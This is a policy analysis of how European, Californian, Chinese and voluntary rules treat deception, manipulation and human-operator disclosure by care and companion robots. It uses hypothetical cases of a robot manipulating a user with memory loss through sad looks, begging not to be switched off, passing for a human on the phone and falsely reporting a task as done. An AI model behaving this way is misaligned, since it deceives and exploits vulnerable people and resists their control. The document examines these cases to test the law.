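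In 2010, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, helped bring together a group of experts who wrote five principles of robotics. Under the fourth, designers shouldn't make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". The group's commentary allows a robot to seem intelligent, and even to offer a kind of companionship, as long as anyone who deals with it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is. By this standard, a care robot may smile at a patient if it also answers honestly when asked what it is. The commentary also warns that once someone is attached to a robot toy, its maker could claim that the toy has needs and charge the family for meeting them.

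The fifth principle is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. The nurse would then know which company to complain to, but she still wouldn't know whether an employee was steering the robot at that moment.

BS 8611, a guide that the British Standards Institution first published in 2016, treats deception as a hazard that designers should identify, assess and reduce. Other hazards it covers include loss of privacy and addiction to robots. It uses the term "ethical harm" for anything likely to compromise psychological, social or environmental well-being, and it advises designers to avoid unnecessary anthropomorphism. Because the guide contains recommendations rather than requirements, a manufacturer could decide that the benefits of giving a robot a sad face outweigh the risk and still claim to have followed it.

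The engineering association IEEE has written two standards relevant to communication. IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At level 3 for users, a person can ask the robot why it just did something. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a particular situation, and at level 5, the robot explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to them. A higher level isn't always better, since constant explanation could exhaust someone with memory loss. An assessor would also have to test whether the robot's explanation gives the real cause of its action.

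IEEE 7014, a standard on emulated empathy, covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate states such as emotions. It would apply to a robot that detects sadness in a person's voice and droops its head in reply. The standard sets out ethical questions for developers to consider throughout design and use.

*Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), an opinion from France's national committee for digital ethics (CNPEN), defines a conversational agent as a machine that interacts with users in natural language, and notes that such agents are usually part of something larger, such as a phone or a robot. It contains 13 recommendations on use, 10 design principles and 11 research questions. Its three main concerns are the status of these agents, their imitation of language and emotion, and whether the public understands what they can do, including their ability to manipulate.

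The committee holds that a machine isn't a moral agent, so the user, the developer, the "trainer" who selects the data, and the manufacturer have to share responsibility for what it says. The committee says developers and manufacturers bear some responsibility in every case. This fits the care robot fairly well, although the list doesn't separately include a care company that leases the machine and decides what it may tell a client. The opinion also dates from a time when most chatbots followed strategies their developers had fixed in advance. CNPEN expected the technology to change quickly and called for further ethical work within three to five years.

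None of these documents binds anyone by itself. A care company could make a standard binding on a maker by writing it into the purchase contract, for example by requiring a particular IEEE 7001 transparency level for users. A court could also consult the standard when deciding whether a maker had taken reasonable care.

### When it is obvious that a robot is a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is a binding rule that requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system. The information must be clear, accessible and given no later than the first interaction. The requirement doesn't apply where it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI system, given the circumstances and the context of use.

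The exception is unlikely to help the care robot on the phone, because the nurse has only a pleasant voice to judge by. A lifelike android at a reception desk would also have to identify itself. By contrast, a robot with visible joints standing in a living room is plainly a machine.

The exception in Article 50 applies only when it is obvious that someone is dealing with an AI system. A visibly robotic body doesn't make this obvious, because a person may be talking through the robot, as happened with the humanoids serving drinks at the Tesla event. If a guest can't tell whether software or an employee is answering, it isn't obvious to her that it is software. On this reading, the exception would rarely cover a robot that switches between the two. A regulator might read the article more loosely and apply the exception to any visible robot. That would be a pity, because the guest would lose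 the information she most needs, which is whether software or a person is answering her.

The test describes a fairly alert adult, and because of her memory loss, the woman won't always be one. However, the preamble to the Act says that providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if they intend the system to interact with such people. A company that sells robots for dementia care does intend this, so it would have a weak case for relying on what an alert adult would notice.

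Even then, the duty ends too early for her. One clear statement on the day the robot arrives could satisfy the timing rule, but she may have forgotten it by the weekend. Article 50 also doesn't require anyone to tell her who else is on the line, even if an employee takes over the robot's voice and she is no longer talking to an AI system.

Article 50 places a separate duty on the care company as the deployer. If the robot infers people's emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, the company must inform everyone exposed to this, including a visiting neighbour. The duty does not restrict which emotions the robot itself displays.

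These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted earlier that year postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but not a provider's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Companion systems may yet be classed as high-risk. Some members of the European Parliament have been pressing for this, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026).

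### What European law counts as manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation outright. A breach has several elements:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
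- She therefore takes a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a deceptive technique.

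Suppose the robot looks sad whenever the woman declines the company's more expensive plan, and she eventually signs up. The sad look may well distort her decision, and her memory loss and loneliness are the kind of vulnerability the second ban is meant to cover. But if the plan costs only a few euros more a month, a court might not find significant harm. The case would be much stronger if the robot persuaded her to hand over her savings. If the robot begs her not to switch it off and she gives in, the harm is probably too small for Article 5 to apply.

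The words "objective or effect" matter for the dispute about intention. If a robot distorts people's choices through a technique that is itself manipulative, its maker can't escape the law simply by showing that it never meant to distort them. In this respect, the law is close to the Sharkeys' view, which is based on what happens to the person deceived. But the threshold for harm is high, so most of the small pressures that a home robot could apply day after day would be lawful under Article 5, even if they fail the test of whether the method would survive being explained.

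### Whether California's definitions reach robots

California has two relevant laws, which apply to robots very differently. The first, which took effect in 2019, defines a bot as an automated online account. It prohibits using a bot to interact online with someone in California while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the deception is meant to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

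A care robot in a kitchen isn't an online account, and neither is its voice on the phone. Even if a court stretched the definition to include them, the law still wouldn't cover most of what matters in a home. It wouldn't apply to a robot that lets the nurse think it is a colleague while discussing pills, because the robot isn't selling anything. It also wouldn't apply to a robot that presses the woman to upgrade her plan without hiding that it is a machine.

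The second law, SB 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. It defines these as AI systems with a natural-language interface that give adaptive, humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The definition doesn't require a screen, and the law seems to cover physical products as well as apps, because it would otherwise hardly need its exception for stand-alone voice assistants. That exception applies only if the assistants neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to provoke emotional responses.

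A talking bear that remembers what a child told it yesterday probably falls within the law's definition, while a toy that plays six recorded phrases does not. The care robot is probably covered too. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but the robot also chats about the crossword and asks the woman how she slept. A court could still disagree, since the legislators were mainly concerned with chat services.

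The duties are narrower than the definition:

- The operator has to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for human. A robot in plain view may therefore never trigger the duty for an adult.
- If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it has to tell her that she is dealing with AI. By default, it also has to remind her at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot isn't human and that she should take a break.
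- The operator has to maintain a protocol for dealing with talk of suicide and self-harm.

SB 243 requires reminders for minors but not for adults with memory loss, who need them at least as much. It also doesn't address whether an AI companion may say that it loves or misses someone. 段 and colleagues note that New York has its own law on AI companions, which is already in force.

### China's rules on emotional services

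Chinese regulators have gone further in regulating the content of the relationship. In April 2026, five government departments issued interim measures on humanlike interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. 段 and colleagues explain that the measures cover AI services for the public in mainland China that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style and provide sustained emotional interaction. The measures exclude customer service, tutoring, work assistants and similar tools unless they involve such interaction.

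In principle, the same rules apply whether the service comes through a phone or a robot. A machine that only reads out pill times would be exempt. The woman's robot would probably be covered because it remembers her, comforts her and talks with her every day. 段 and colleagues give children's companion toys as a typical case of embodied AI with emotional interaction, and warn that one product can fall under several sets of rules at once.

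Providers must disclose that the service is AI. They also face bans that have no close equivalent in the California laws. A service must not encourage self-harm, verbally abuse its users, flatter them excessively, or induce emotional dependence that damages their real relationships. It also must not use emotional manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions, which could include purchases. As the lawyers describe it, the ban on manipulation looks broader than Article 5, because they mention harm to a user's lawful rights and interests rather than significant harm. Its breadth in practice will depend on what officials count as an unreasonable decision.

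The rules for children are the most specific. Providers must offer a mode for minors that includes time limits, blocked characters and risk warnings, and they may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Other humanlike services for children under 14 need a guardian's consent. A care robot could therefore tell the granddaughter a story with her parents' consent, but it couldn't play the role of a grandmother to her.

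The measures are less strict for older people. They encourage companionship services for this group but forbid providers from exploiting humanlike features to get older users to do things. Providers must also display safety warnings and respond promptly when an older user asks for help.

The care company would have two further duties. It would have to intervene if a user faced a clear risk to her life or health, or a major financial loss, and where necessary contact a guardian or emergency contact. A serious fall would count, even if the woman had asked the robot not to tell the nurse, but a harmless stumble probably wouldn't. The company would also need separate consent to train models on data from these interactions, so it couldn't treat her acceptance of the robot as permission to train its next model on what she told it in confidence. 段 and colleagues think that companies which merely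 let people opt out may have to change their practice.

The lawyers are more optimistic about disclosure than the evidence warrants. They expect emotional dependence to become much less likely once users clearly know they are dealing with a machine, but people form bonds with robots they know to be robots. They also suggest that a body may leave less room for emotional projection than text or voice alone, because today's robots are still visibly unlike people. This is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with studies in which people trusted and obeyed a robot in the room more than an agent on a screen. The lawyers are more convincing on privacy, where they say that China's personal information law provides a basic framework but no practical guidance for a device that is always present and always sensing.

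China's internet regulator invited comments until 6 May 2026 on draft measures that would set separate rules for animated characters, or "digital virtual humans". The measures would require a prominent label throughout the interaction, and they also cover the use of dead people's likenesses. If a widow were offered an on-screen character with her husband's face and voice, the provisions on likenesses would matter more to her than any of the rules on robots.

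### What China asks of robot developers

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry easily recognisable markers that prominently show what they are. The guidelines also forbid robots to hide that they are machines, or to pose as people on purpose when someone might be taken in.

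This account has no exception for obvious machines, so a robot with bare metal arms would carry a marker too. The nurse on the phone can't see a marker, but the ban on concealment could cover that call if the developer had given the robot a human name and a habit of saying "um".

The guidelines are also unusual in addressing what developers train a robot to achieve. If a robot offers emotional interaction or long-term companionship, developers should assess the risks of attachment, dependence and difficulty in leaving. They should give users ways to end both an interaction and the relationship, and they must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment, as the Global Times reports. An auditor could check the last rule by reading the training objectives, without having to judge whether a user is too attached to the robot.

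A developer could still comply on paper while building a robot that fosters attachment. If it trains the robot to maximise satisfaction ratings, and lonely customers give high ratings to a robot that says it missed them, attachment will grow without being listed as an objective. The European phrase "objective or effect" would cover this case. The guidelines' separate requirement that developers prevent emotional manipulation and excessive dependence may partly cover it, but compliance with that requirement is harder to audit.

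*我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, summarizes China's ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots. According to the summary, developers announcing results should describe them objectively, avoid one-sided exaggeration and correct misleading statements. This would apply to a demonstration in which a hidden operator controls the robot. The guidelines also call for developers to build in a way for a human to intervene and take control. This serves safety, but the summary mentions no duty to tell the person in the room when an operator takes over.

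The word "must" in these reports makes the guidelines sound more binding than they are. In *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, 谷 (2026) reported for the People's Daily that the ministry issued them as a reference for research institutions and researchers. The guidelines may still have influence through ethical review, since reviewers looking for criteria could easily turn to them. China has had a procedure for ethical review of AI projects since April 2026, and 段 and colleagues think companion robots may need a second review by outside experts because they affect people's emotions.

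Binding rules on humanoids are further off. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's standards committee published a framework in February 2026 that has a part on safety and ethics, together with a separate initiative on managing robots' identities, according to 夏 and 胡 (2026), in *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布*. On 2 December the ministry opened a consultation on its plan for a mandatory ethics standard. Wiedza o Chinach's *Chiny chcą chronić ludzi przed emocjonalnym uzależnieniem od robotów* (2026), a report on a Polish news site about China, lists what the standard would require:

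- The robot constantly reminds its user that it is a machine.
- Makers limit functions that encourage excessive attachment.
- One button turns off simulated emotion.
- Intimate physical contact needs the user's explicit consent.
- Makers encrypt biometric data, delete the robot's stored information after a set period, and make sure that nobody can recover it after disposal.
- Each robot has an identifier that nobody can alter.

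The button is the most interesting of these because it would let the woman decide how much pretence she wants. It would need some care in her case, because she might turn the smile off, forget by the next day, and wonder why the robot seemed cross with her. The constant reminder would suit her better, as long as a label on the robot's chest would count as one.

The ministry allows 18 months to write each standard, so this one is unlikely to be ready before the middle of 2028. The ministry expects Chinese companies to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, up from about 20,000 in 2025. UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, three of the leading makers, are due to help write the standard. They know what is technically feasible, but they also have a commercial interest in how it defines excessive attachment.

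### Where the rules leave gaps

The table compares the instruments by norm. The last column contains guidance and plans, which nobody yet has to follow.

| Norm | EU AI Act | California's two laws | China's interaction measures | Not binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine identity | Disclose unless obvious | Disclose if a companion could pass for human; no deceptive online bots in sales or elections | Disclose | EPSRC: transparent machine nature. Chinese guidelines: visible marker. Planned Chinese standard: constant reminder |
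| Human operator | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | EPSRC: a traceable responsible person. Planned standard: a fixed identifier |
| Recording | Notice of emotion recognition; otherwise left to data protection law | Left to privacy law | Separate consent for training on interaction data | BS 8611: privacy as a hazard. Planned standard: encryption and deletion |
| Ability | No general duty to show a robot's limits | No general duty | No specific duty | IEEE 7001: explanations. Chinese guidelines: no exaggerated results |
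| Simulated emotion | No specific duty | No specific duty | No inducing of harmful dependence | IEEE 7014. Chinese guidelines: attachment not a goal. Planned standard: an off button |
| Manipulation | Banned if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Only deceptive online bots | Banned if it leads to unreasonable decisions | EPSRC: no exploiting of vulnerable users. Chinese guidelines: prevent emotional manipulation |
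| Children | Ban on exploiting age, with the same harm threshold | Disclosure and regular reminders for known minors | Special mode; no virtual partners or relatives | Chinese guidelines: separate risk assessment |

Duan (段) and colleagues see disclosure of AI identity as the minimum on which China, the EU and the United States are converging. The laws cover disclosure of human operators least. Legislators wrote them with chatbots in mind, where the usual fear is that a machine will pass for a person. With robots, people may also mistake a human operator for software. Data protection law may require the company to say who receives a robot's pictures, but people can't learn from a privacy notice that an operator is connected at that moment.

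The row on ability contains nearly as few rules. General consumer law forbids false advertising, so a maker can't claim that its robot catches people who fall if it doesn't. But no instrument in the table clearly requires the robot to correct someone who assumes from its arms that it can. None directly addresses a robot that says it has finished a task when the oven is still on, though this may be the most common kind of false statement home robots make.

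### What is known of enforcement

A company that breaches Article 5 of the AI Act faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Article 50, the limits are €15 million or 3%. Article 50's duty to disclose has applied only since August 2026, so regulators have had little time to show how they will interpret the exception for when it is obvious that a person is dealing with a machine.

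So far, the more instructive cases have come from older, more general laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million. In Florida, a federal court allowed a lawsuit over a Character.AI companion chatbot to proceed. According to 段 and colleagues, the court declined at that stage to treat a language model's output as automatically protected speech. It also held that product liability law could apply to complaints about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling is preliminary and doesn't decide who is right, but its reasoning should carry over easily to robots, since a robot's eyelids closing while its camera keeps recording is plainly a matter of design.

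Regulators have also acted against physical toys. In 2017, Germany's Federal Network Agency banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla because its hidden microphone could transmit nearby conversations. The agency relied on a law against disguised surveillance devices, so it didn't have to define robot deception. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Apitor, which makes programmable robot toys, of letting a third party collect children's location through its app without their parents' consent. Apitor settled and agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the authorities suspended because the company couldn't pay.

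SB 243 lets people who have suffered an injury sue the operator for at least $1,000 per violation. This works for users who know that something has gone wrong and can prove it. The woman with memory loss may not recall whether the robot told her about its cameras, and people may blame a robot's lie on the robot alone. China relies more on checks before anyone complains. Under the interaction measures, a provider must file a safety assessment with the provincial internet regulator when it launches a humanlike service, changes its technology significantly, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active ones a month. App stores must check the services they distribute. A leased robot delivered with its software already installed may never pass through an app store, so the check would depend on the assessment its provider files.
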